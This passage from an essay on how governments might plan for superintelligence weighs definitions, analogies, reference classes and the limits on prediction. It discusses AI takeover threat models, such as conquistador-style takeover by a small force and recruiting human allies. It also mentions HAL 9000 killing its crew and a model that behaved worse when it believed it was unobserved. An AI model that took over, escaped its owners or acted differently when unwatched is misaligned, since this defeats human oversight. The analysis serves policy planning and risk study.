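Other critics object to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that people only seem to have general intelligence because they can't see their own blind spots. On this view, evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed. We call Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess because we compare him with other people. The paper concludes that even he shows how bad humans are at chess, since an ordinary programmer can now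 write a program that beats him easily.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of this argument. They said a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

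They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all the others when averaged over every possible problem. A system that spreads its resources over every problem should therefore do worse than one that concentrates on particular ones. As they put it, the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. For the most important work, they would build the strongest available specialists and deliberately combine them into larger systems.

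The theorem is less of an obstacle to superintelligence than this suggests. Its average includes countless problems that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. Bostrom's definition covers only domains of interest, which share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that some large models already send each query to a specialised part of the model. A company could sell such a model as one product, and a regulator would have no reason to care that it was made of specialised parts.

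Their proposed replacement, a superhuman adaptable intelligence, could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, as well as at useful tasks people can't do. Once it had learned to do so, it would probably meet Bostrom's definition. They add a different measurement, the speed at which a system picks up new skills. This would be valuable to the official, because a system that can become expert in an unfamiliar field within days might pass tests of dangerous skills today and fail them next week.

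Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions a different part of the definition. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), she pointed out that AI companies now tend to promise machines that can do any "cognitive" task, which leaves out plumbing and nursing. Many people who study minds doubt that thinking can be separated so neatly from having a body, because much of what we know comes from physical and emotional experience. If they are right, a system trained in a data centre might have odd gaps even in its reasoning. It would also need people or robots to carry out the physical parts of its plans, which would give planners a chance to intervene. But it could do a great deal of damage without them, such as by committing fraud or attacking a power grid.

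The lack of a clear boundary is a poor reason to abandon these terms. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, yet British law can require headlights on unlit roads from half an hour after sunset. Lawmakers chose a time that drivers can check and that is close enough to when it gets dark. A stronger objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, but this only rules out measuring it with a single score. People could still recognize that a system outperformed them in nearly every domain without combining the domains.

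### Whether "super" only means better equipped

Another argument is that machines will outperform us but will not think in a better way. On this view, the six advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds only let machines do the same kind of thinking with better equipment. The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can increase our own with computers.

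This would be reassuring if it were true, because experts could always check a machine's plan, given enough time. But if the justification for a plan had a million steps and an expert checked one a minute, eight hours a day without a day off, she would need nearly six years. Checking every step might not help her understand the plan either. In the earlier example, a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper without a mistake and still have no idea why the move was good.

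The people who make the equipment argument don't generally conclude that AI is safe. They worry about familiar faults happening faster than people are used to. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 has orders to complete its mission and also to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. Bad instructions and control of the life support are enough to make HAL dangerous, even if it has no thought that a person couldn't have. The remedy is to look for contradictory instructions before a system starts work, and to keep it away from controls that could kill people before anyone can react.

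That is sound advice, but accepting it means accepting most of what Bostrom claimed, because speed and collective superintelligence are both matters of equipment. The argument counts only against quality superintelligence, and it isn't decisive even there, because a difference in speed can hardly explain the gap between chimpanzees and people.

### Services and social technologies

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wanted to replace the picture of a single superhuman agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people actually develop AI. Researchers build systems for particular tasks and increasingly use AI to help build them. If this continues, AI will speed up its own development, but the improvement will be spread over many tools and teams, with no one machine rewriting itself.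 Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, because they would include the service of developing new ones.

Each service would have a limited task, a budget and a deadline. To plan a hospital, one system might propose designs while others separately checked the cost, fire safety and effect on traffic, and then people would choose. None of these systems would need long-term goals. Drexler accepted that someone could also build a dangerous agent with such goals, but he thought a world that already had superhuman services for security and planning would be much better able to deal with it.

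The obvious difficulty is that customers may prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system which acts for itself will beat one that waits for a person to approve its advice, and will learn faster because it can choose what to investigate. Large companies are at least trying agents, judging by McKinsey's figures. Drexler's separate checks would also be weaker if the services shared a base model, because the services would tend to miss the same flaws, as Amodei's copies would.

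Limited tasks can also add up to an unlimited one. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing attack, a criminal uses AI to read public profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Each request looks innocent, and only the criminal's own program connects them. They use the example to show why training a model to refuse bad requests won't stop misuse, but it applies equally to Drexler's services. A planner who adopts his picture has to watch the connections between services as well as the services themselves.

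Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans go further and deny that today's large models are best understood as agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price summarizes what millions of buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail, and a language model does something similar with what people have written. Farrell and colleagues want governments to ask who gains and loses from this, including whether writers still get paid and whether everyone ends up reading the same bland summary. Societies answered such questions about print with editors, libraries and copyright, and large models may need new institutions too.

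The comparison describes well how chatbots affect public knowledge. It fits less well when a model runs programs and uses the results to try again, because its output is then no longer just a digest of human writing. Like all mathematics, the verified proofs of 2026 build on what mathematicians had already written, but the proofs themselves were new.

### A plan without the word

If the official followed these critics, she would use her one large programme to secure hospital and grid software. Better-defended hospitals are worth having whether the attacker is a superintelligence, a criminal with a chatbot or a teenager, so she doesn't have to predict which it will be. She could still require DNA screening by law. Securing the data centres would become a lower priority, because it protects a single barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to fail. They warn that governments neglect resilience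 because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a company takes only an order. She should therefore specify in her plan which agency will pay each hospital to fix its software, and by when.

A planner would need two estimates of warning time. For jobs and the wider economy, figures on how many firms use AI support a planning period of years, long enough for ordinary consultation and legislation. For attacks, she should assume the few months between the release of the best closed model and that of a similar one anyone can download. Neither estimate covers a sudden advance inside a laboratory, which the figures on firms would not show until well afterwards.

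She would drop the licence for developers of superintelligence and could instead write rules about what an AI system may do in a particular setting, such as whether it may change a patient's dose or cut power to a district without a person's approval. Drexler's limits on how long a system runs, how much it spends and whether it can start other systems would also work as legal limits. A company knows these things before it switches the system on, but no one can know that early whether the system will meet a definition based on performance. Rules about hospitals and power grids don't cover a model that a laboratory is still testing or using only for its own research. To cover such models, she would have to require laboratories to report serious incidents and protect employees who disclose them, and Narayanan and Kapoor support both measures.

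## What analogies and reference classes can tell us

Much of the advice so far depends on a comparison. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to a chess program, Amodei compares it to a country of geniuses, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the official drafting the government's plan can hardly avoid comparisons, but she can check how much of the advice each one supports.

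An analogy applies the causal structure of a known case to an unknown one. A doctor who thinks of the heart as a pump can predict that a leaking valve will make it work harder, even if she has never seen one. One good case is enough, but the analogy misleads if the new thing works differently. A reference class uses the frequency of an outcome in past cases to estimate how likely it is in a new one. If 3 in every 100 patients have died during an operation, the doctor can tell the next patient that his risk is about 3% without knowing why the others died. This requires many cases, and the new one has to be fairly typical of them.

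### Four analogies and the plans they suggest

Bostrom pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. In this analogy, a more intelligent species gains control of the resources that other species live on, and harms them mainly by using those resources for itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice, so extra intelligence doesn't always bring control. The main difference from AI is that gorillas had no part in making us, whereas people train and test AI systems and can decline to build them. A planner who accepts the analogy would want to act before superintelligent systems exist, because gorillas have had no chance to change their position since people gained control. But the analogy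 doesn't help her decide whether to prioritize hospital software or the screening of DNA orders.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century to argue that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined, which some people had thought necessary. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and conquered it. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his side. Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of these victories. He also credits the invaders' experience of conquest, which the locals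 lacked, and their skill at judging whom they could recruit and which promises they could break.

Some readers objected that smallpox was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that a society that has lost 90% of its people is hardly a civilisation any more. Kokotajlo replied that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's success. He added that if a small force could take a region 10,000 times its size, a 90% loss would still leave an imbalance of about 1,000 to one. But Barnett's point was that the survivors could no longer coordinate, so their strength might have fallen by far more than 90%. After reading several history books, Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

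The conquistadors arrived with ships and weapons that their opponents had never controlled, while an AI starts out on computers that people own and can switch off. Their opponents also had little time to learn what they were facing. Japan had more time when it met far better-armed Western powers in the 1850s, and it modernised fast enough to avoid conquest. A planner who takes this analogy seriously would worry less about robots than about people who side with an AI or follow its advice. She might fund ways for the public to tell who is addressing them, and agreements that make it harder to turn one agency or country against another.

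Companies are a less extreme comparison. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has observed that a company often pursues something other than a simple average of what its people want. The same could happen in a system built from many AI models, even if each model seemed harmless by itself. Companies can also acquire power that nobody planned to give them. In 1757 the East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal, partly because the company had persuaded his commander to change sides, and eight years later the company was collecting Bengal's taxes.

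A company's employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists, and AI models might do none of these things. Yudkowsky would add that companies make mistakes outsiders can predict. Planners who treated a superintelligence like a company would use audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Those measures work on companies because directors fear fines and prison, so they should work on the companies that build AI. They might have no effect on an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

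The analogy with nuclear weapons suggests the most detailed plan. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, so inspectors can watch the few places that can make them. The most capable AI models need advanced chips, which also come from very few suppliers, so a government would track chips, restrict their export and guard the data centres. The main difference is that a thief can copy a trained model at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium. Reproducing a given level of AI also gets much easier every year as hardware and methods improve, while building a bomb is still difficult. Controls on chips would therefore gain some time, but they would not last as long as controls on uranium have.

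Even the history behind an analogy can be wrong. People who want AI researchers to keep dangerous results secret sometimes cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. Their silence about graphite supposedly led Germany to build its reactor experiments around heavy water, which crippled its programme. The historian Mark Walker later found in German records that a German physicist had told the army how to make graphite pure enough for a reactor. The army chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons.

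Conquests and disasters are also easier to remember than failed attempts. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen risks of superintelligence with historical precedents, and its writer later agreed that it would have been stronger with some examples of successful defences. Kokotajlo argues that three such victories by people from one small region within a few years can't be luck, and he is probably right. But a list of victories shows only that a small force sometimes wins. To estimate how often, we would also have to count the expeditions that failed.

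### How comparisons get into law

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. Each analogy draws officials towards particular remedies. If they see AI as a product, consumer safety law seems to cover it. If they see it as a weapon, they think of arms control, and if they see it as "autocomplete on steroids", they may doubt that it needs much control.

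Maas shows that the choice of analogy has mattered before. For more than a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. This helped justify a larger military role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American judges deciding cases about censorship by search engines tended to treat search results like newspaper editorials. A similar choice could determine who pays when a chatbot defames someone. The chatbot's owner may be able to claim the protection that US law gives websites for material posted by others if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for everything the chatbot writes if the court treats it as an author.

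Most of this evidence comes from case histories, which make it hard to separate the effect of a word from the interests of the people who chose it. The military might have wanted a cyber command whatever it called the internet. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment that did separate the two. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But even in the virus group, a majority preferred policing. This suggests that an analogy can probably influence close decisions, but not all decisions.

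The official should also consider his examples of legal definitions that went out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds that did not allow for how quickly ordinary computers would improve. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed one that could travel through space without technically entering orbit. A licence based on 10^26 training operations could fail in the same way, so she should include a date by which the regulator must review the number.

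### Barnett's objection to analogies

Barnett dislikes most analogies for AI risk because listeners take them for arguments. An analogy can give someone a detailed picture of how future AI will behave even if the speaker had no model of that behaviour. Cotra, for example, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming for years and then tear its owner's face off. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that training can go wrong, but to show that it probably will, she needs a reason to think AI resembles chimpanzees more than dogs.

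Barnett makes the same complaint about the analogy with evolution. People who fear AI often argue that training a system towards a goal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal, because evolution selected our ancestors for having children, yet modern people use contraception. Barnett suggests instead comparing AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime. A modern person and a prehistoric one grew up with different experiences, so they are more like two separately trained systems than one system in a new environment. He would rather people argued directly from evidence about AI. He expects AI systems to learn from human writing, do jobs designed for people and face constant inspection.

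One critic replied that Barnett's future systems don't exist either. Barnett calls his expectation a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but he doesn't spell out the model behind it, and extrapolating requires choosing which trends to extend and for how long. An analogy at least lets everyone see which assumption to challenge. For example, if Cotra compares AI to a chimpanzee, a listener can answer that nobody has bred chimpanzees for obedience.

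Analogies can expose assumptions, as the critic says, but Barnett is right that they can't confirm them. Cotra's chimpanzee analogy suggests that training may change how an animal behaves around its owner without removing the impulse to attack. Researchers can test for something similar in AI. Anthropic found that a model behaved worse when it thought nobody was evaluating it, and this is evidence about AI itself that doesn't depend on the chimpanzee analogy.

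### The outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, described two ways of making a forecast. In the inside view, people study the plan and imagine how it will unfold. In the outside view, they ignore most of the details and look at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past results, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

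Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked a colleague, Seymour Fox, about similar teams, Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. In an account published in McKinsey Quarterly, he later called the accuracy of that forecast a fluke. He argued more generally that a properly chosen reference class gives forecasters a rough idea of the right answer and may show that the inside view isn't even close.

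Reference classes work well for building projects because there are many past projects to count and the same optimism affects nearly all of them. The economist Bent Flyvbjerg compiled a database of major projects, which planners have used to adjust estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. According to *The outside view*, a chapter from Jason Collins's online course notes, planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. A finance ministry can therefore lower the demand forecast for a new rail project before reading the reasons behind it.

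Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed for years about whether reference classes can be used to forecast something as new as superintelligence. Hanson used a reference class of sudden increases in the growth of the world economy. He estimated roughly that the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of about 67. If the next increase falls in the same range, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson expected people to explain why the next case would be an exception, as they had during the dotcom boom, and advised readers to listen with a wary open mind.

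Yudkowsky answered that anyone can choose a different reference class. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a reader who put the intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had supposedly never come true. The class of enormous changes in society would have contained many real examples. Yudkowsky called this exchange "reference class tennis". He argued that for predictions twenty years ahead, choosing one class out of a hundred amounts to assuming the conclusion. He also accused Hanson of choosing selectively. Hanson expected AIs to trade peacefully with people, and Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning didn't lead Hanson to expect peaceful aliens.

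*Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's later complaint that someone who relies on a single preferred reference class "claims to know too much". This seems a fair criticism of Hanson's growth forecast. Its range of three weeks to three months sounds precise, but it depends on two ratios, and two past cases can't show how unusual a third might be.

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argues that a past frequency holds only while whatever produced it stays the same. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, but someone might if the government dismissed the guards. Or suppose that human engineers have doubled the speed of computers every two years. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take two years, the one after it a year, and the one after that six months. On paper, infinitely many doublings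 would fit into four years. That can't happen, so the calculation isn't a forecast, but it shows that nobody could simply extend the old trend.

Hanson doubts that AI that improves AI would be such a break with the past. In the 2008 post that opens his debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he notes that toolmaking companies already use tools to make better tools, and that these cycles contribute to ordinary economic growth. They therefore agree that a reference class needs a stable cause, but disagree about whether AI that improves AI is the same cause as before. No list of past cases can settle that, because it depends on how AI research works.

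### Six reference classes for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used many reference classes together to produce a prior, a starting estimate that a forecaster can adjust for other evidence. His prior for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. His prior for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. The table gives his weighted average for each class over the first fifty years.

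| Reference class | What he counted | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out; land and animal life that people took over | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Known threats of human extinction | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.00539% | |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs, citizens and assets | | 20% |
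| Earlier inventions | Inventions that might have seemed threatening or transformative | 3.94% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded accidents; work that machines could automate | 0.0718% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.29% | |

The estimate from species is more than 1,200 times the estimate from known extinction threats. Freitas-Groff gave these two reference classes the most weight. He suspected that the estimate from known threats was too low, because a superhuman AI, unlike an asteroid, might be trying to kill people.

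His result also depended heavily on how he averaged the classes. The ordinary average of the two extreme estimates, 6.69% and 0.00539%, is about 3.3%, nearly all of which comes from the larger number. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.19%. With all the classes and weights included, he got an extinction risk of about 4% by the ordinary method and 0.03% by the geometric one. Neither method is obviously right when the classes disagree this much.

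The extinction rate for the species reference class depends on which species are grouped with humans. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out after people arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. If the other species in the class caused no extinctions, the average falls to 6.25% across all eight species of great ape and 0.11% across all 450 species of primate. Carlsmith's point about chimpanzees and mice supports using the larger classes. Someone who thinks humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never reached, and that AI will cross it too, would use the 50%.

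How time is measured matters just as much. People took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so the rate over fifty calendar years is roughly zero. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to that answer and half to the assumption that AI would do as much computation in those fifty years as humanity had done over its whole history, and would cause as many extinctions. He acknowledges that the exercise is rough. The summary of his analysis gives 6.69% for this class, but the body gives 8.24%.

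His most interesting result is that the priors for control, which average between 16% and 26%, are far higher than the priors for extinction. This would be a reason for the official to plan for a world in which people survive but have lost much of their control. But the evidence for this result is weak. One of his measures of government control is the share of people who are citizens of some state, which is 99.9%, but citizens often control their governments to some extent. The 30.5% measures how much work machines might do, and a company that automates its accounts still decides what to do with the money. The 13.7% for inventions is the chance that a major one transforms the world, not a share of resources.

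### Counting dangerous inventions

The class of earlier inventions looks like the natural one for AI, and its arithmetic is simple enough to check. Humanity has survived every invention so far. A forecaster who used the raw frequency would put the risk from the next dangerous invention at zero, which is too confident. Freitas-Groff therefore started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which has the same effect as adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record:

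estimated risk = (extinctions + 0.5) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of dangerous inventions so far. With no extinctions this becomes 0.5/(n + 1). If there have been 7 such inventions, the estimate is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. If there have been 81, it is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. These are close to the highest and lowest figures that Freitas-Groff obtained, and his average of 3.94% lies between them.

The number of extinctions is zero in both cases, so the estimates differ only because they count different numbers of inventions. Freitas-Groff picked from a list of historic inventions those for which he could construct a story of extinction. Someone who could construct more such stories would have counted more inventions and estimated a lower risk. He also tried counting broad categories, so that a weapon and its improved successor counted once, and got 5%. The choice of prior matters less. Adding one extinction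 and one survival, instead of half of each, would give 11% for 7 inventions and 1.2% for 81, slightly less than double in each case.

Surviving seven dangerous inventions is also weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 48% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all seven. With 81 inventions, a risk of only 5.5% from each would leave the same 1% chance. And only survivors can compile the list, so it would show no extinctions whatever the true risk had been.

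### Whether superintelligence can escape every class

In the 2026 essay *But AI is Different*, an unnamed writer argues that people who fear superintelligence dismiss every precedent by claiming that AI is different in kind. If a sceptic points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they answer that a superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien than any slave. If the sceptic points to a bottleneck, they answer that enough intelligence would find a way round it. In the writer's view, they leave the future system so vague that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way their argument needs. The writer thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%, since no observation could change their estimates.

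The essayist adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to GDP, despite extensive records of both. Predicting the effects of an unprecedented system by argument alone should be even harder.

A commenter called Luci, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with a stake in the question, replied that this applies to both sides. If nobody can show that AI differs from slaves or earlier technologies in the ways that matter, nobody can show that it resembles them in those ways either, so including an unprecedented system in a reference class is as arbitrary as excluding it. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and that great uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution.

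Luci is right about the symmetry but reaches the conclusion too quickly. Caution has drawbacks, and great uncertainty does not show which precaution to take. Some choices of reference class are also less arbitrary than others. Another reader of the essay accepted that earlier technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether it could eventually do all human cognitive work. Electricity and television had no mechanism for doing all that work, so their failure to do it is hardly evidence about AI.

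The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against anyone who expects AI to break an old pattern but won't name a difference that somebody could check. But the claim that "AI will speed up its own development because it can do the research that improves it" is testable, because it specifies what would break the pattern and implies predictions about the present. AI companies should be handing more of their research to their models, and progress should accelerate as they do. If they hand over most of the work and progress continues at the old rate, that would be evidence against the claim. The essayist uses this kind of evidence too, arguing that no firm fires its coders to buy more computing power. People on both sides could write down now what they expect to see in AI laboratories over the next two years.

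### Where past frequencies still help

A reference class is informative if a forecaster can list its members before looking at how they turned out, if there are enough of them, and if the same causes will operate in the new case. Rail projects pass all three tests. Any list of threatening inventions depends heavily on the forecaster's judgment about what to include, there have been too few growth transitions, and asteroids kill people by a different mechanism than an AI would. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several classes, which protects a forecaster from relying on one bad choice, but averaging them doesn't make the forecast reliable if they are all unsuitable.

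*The Outside View isn't magic* proposes that the better way to settle a dispute over which reference class to use is to look for a model with enough variables and data to make the class unnecessary. Such a model isn't always available. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, held for decades without agreement on its cause, and companies still planned around it successfully. The risk of relying on such a trend is that nobody knows what would end it.

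The official's best reference classes concern her own side. She can find out how long hospitals took to install earlier security updates, how often large government software projects ran late, and how many months it took to pass previous emergency bills. Most of the people and institutions that caused those delays will also carry out her plan. If similar hospital programmes were due to take two years and took five, she should assume that hers will take about five.

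To choose a warning time, she needs to know how long her preparations will take and how long AI developers will leave her. She can learn only the first from the records. If preparing takes five years and she can't rule out a warning of six months, she has to start before there is any clear sign. She doesn't need to decide whether a superintelligence is more like a conquistador or a company to reach that conclusion.

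## How far performance can rise above the human level

The official can learn from her records how slowly her own side works, but not how much better than people an AI system could become. That depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. If most important tasks have little headroom, a large group of excellent experts would work close to the limit, and Amodei's country of geniuses could do nearly everything a superintelligence could. A planner would only need to know how many experts there were and how fast they worked. If there is a lot of headroom, the experts' best plan might fall far short of the best possible one, and a planner who pictured a superintelligence as a group of experts would miss most of what she should prepare for.

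Yudkowsky's argument from Deep Blue assumes a lot of headroom above human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect very little above trained teams in forecasting. Both could be right, because headroom varies from task to task. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom because it is so easy, while chess has plenty. Pinball has little because the ball's path soon becomes impossible for anyone to predict, so even an extremely intelligent player could not plan far ahead.

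### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, but they list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Sending signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, or storing unlimited information in a finite space |
| Real time | Knowing the result of an experiment before it has run, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it |
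| Physical manipulation | Building every arrangement of matter that logic allows, or building anything instantly and at no cost |
| Ignorance | Exactly predicting or controlling what nobody can exactly measure |
| Computational complexity | Solving the hardest cases of some problems in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Having one method that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

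Some of these limits are far beyond what people or machines do now. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum. The speed of light is a tighter constraint. A signal needs at least 57 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney, which would feel like nearly six seconds to a mind running at 100 times human speed. That delay would be disruptive in a conversation but would hardly affect a plan that takes weeks.

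The limits from complexity theory are often weaker in practice than they look, because they usually concern the worst cases, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A salesman visiting 20 cities can choose from about 60 quadrillion routes. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route as the number of cities grows, but ordinary software finds routes that are very close to the shortest. Some of these limits are also unproved. One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it that AI systems produced in 2026. These may turn out to be wrong, but planners shouldn't rely on an unproved conjecture for safety.

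Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Finding the limit for a particular task requires analysing that task.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) did this for a simplified pinball table with three round discs near the top. The ball bounces between the discs without friction, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is 5 cm.

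Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points, so they bounce off at slightly different angles and keep separating as they cross the gap. When they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least

new distance = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

The same happens to a player's uncertainty about a single ball's position. An initial uncertainty of 10^−10 metres, about the diameter of an atom, grows to at least half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm after 12. This is larger than a disc's radius, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

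Better measurement helps little. A player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after four bounces. Making the measurement a million times more precise, down to the size of an atom, would add only eight more bounces.

Heninger calls 12 bounces the limit for any intelligence, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but this limit seems too low. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second, the principle would allow a precision more than ten million times finer than an atom, enough for about ten more bounces. Nobody could build a table that smooth, though. The correction also supports his main point, since such a large improvement in precision would give the player only about ten more bounces.

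In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than guessing from a place's historical averages. Averages and other statistics often remain predictable, so a superintelligence might forecast how wet next June will be much better than it could forecast rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson also cite evidence that neurons can behave chaotically. They think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable even in principle, though nobody has established how much.

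People still become very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, avoiding the discs where they would lose control. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* remarked that control usually works this way, by avoiding situations that require genius when possible. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can control some systems that nobody can predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright.

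The same essay objects to the argument from chaos that if chaos made planning nearly useless, people couldn't plan either. Chaos would leave little room to plan better than people do only if people had already found most of the predictable patterns in the world and no plan could avoid the unpredictable parts, and nobody has come close to showing that both are true.

A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, also on LessWrong, pointed out that a system can lack omniscience and still have room to perform above the human level. A system that was good at planning would choose plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Chaos does discredit stories in which an AI gains control of factories by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events, but it is no objection to a plan that the AI can correct every day.

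### What more of the same data cannot supply

Missing data limits prediction even in systems that aren't chaotic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, gives an example from polling. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. Without any assumption about those who didn't answer, his support among everyone could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting a million more people would hardly narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same.

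Pollsters get a single number by assuming that people who don't answer are similar to those who do. If they assumed only that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, their estimate of Trump's support would be a range from about 49.5% to 59.3%, before allowing for sampling error. Nearly all of this precision comes from the assumption. A better reasoner might choose better assumptions, but Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning is on course to choose them better than people do. They leave open whether some future kind of AI could.

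An AI could also collect different data. A pollster can visit some of the people who didn't answer, and an AI could hire someone to visit them. So the limit applies to any mind that has to work with the data it already has, but if it can collect more, the question is how long that would take.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much a factory would gain from one more worker, and the answer depends on what else it has. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wants people to ask the same about intelligence, and suggests five things that could hold it back once it is plentiful:

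- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, equipment takes time to build, and people take time to answer. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
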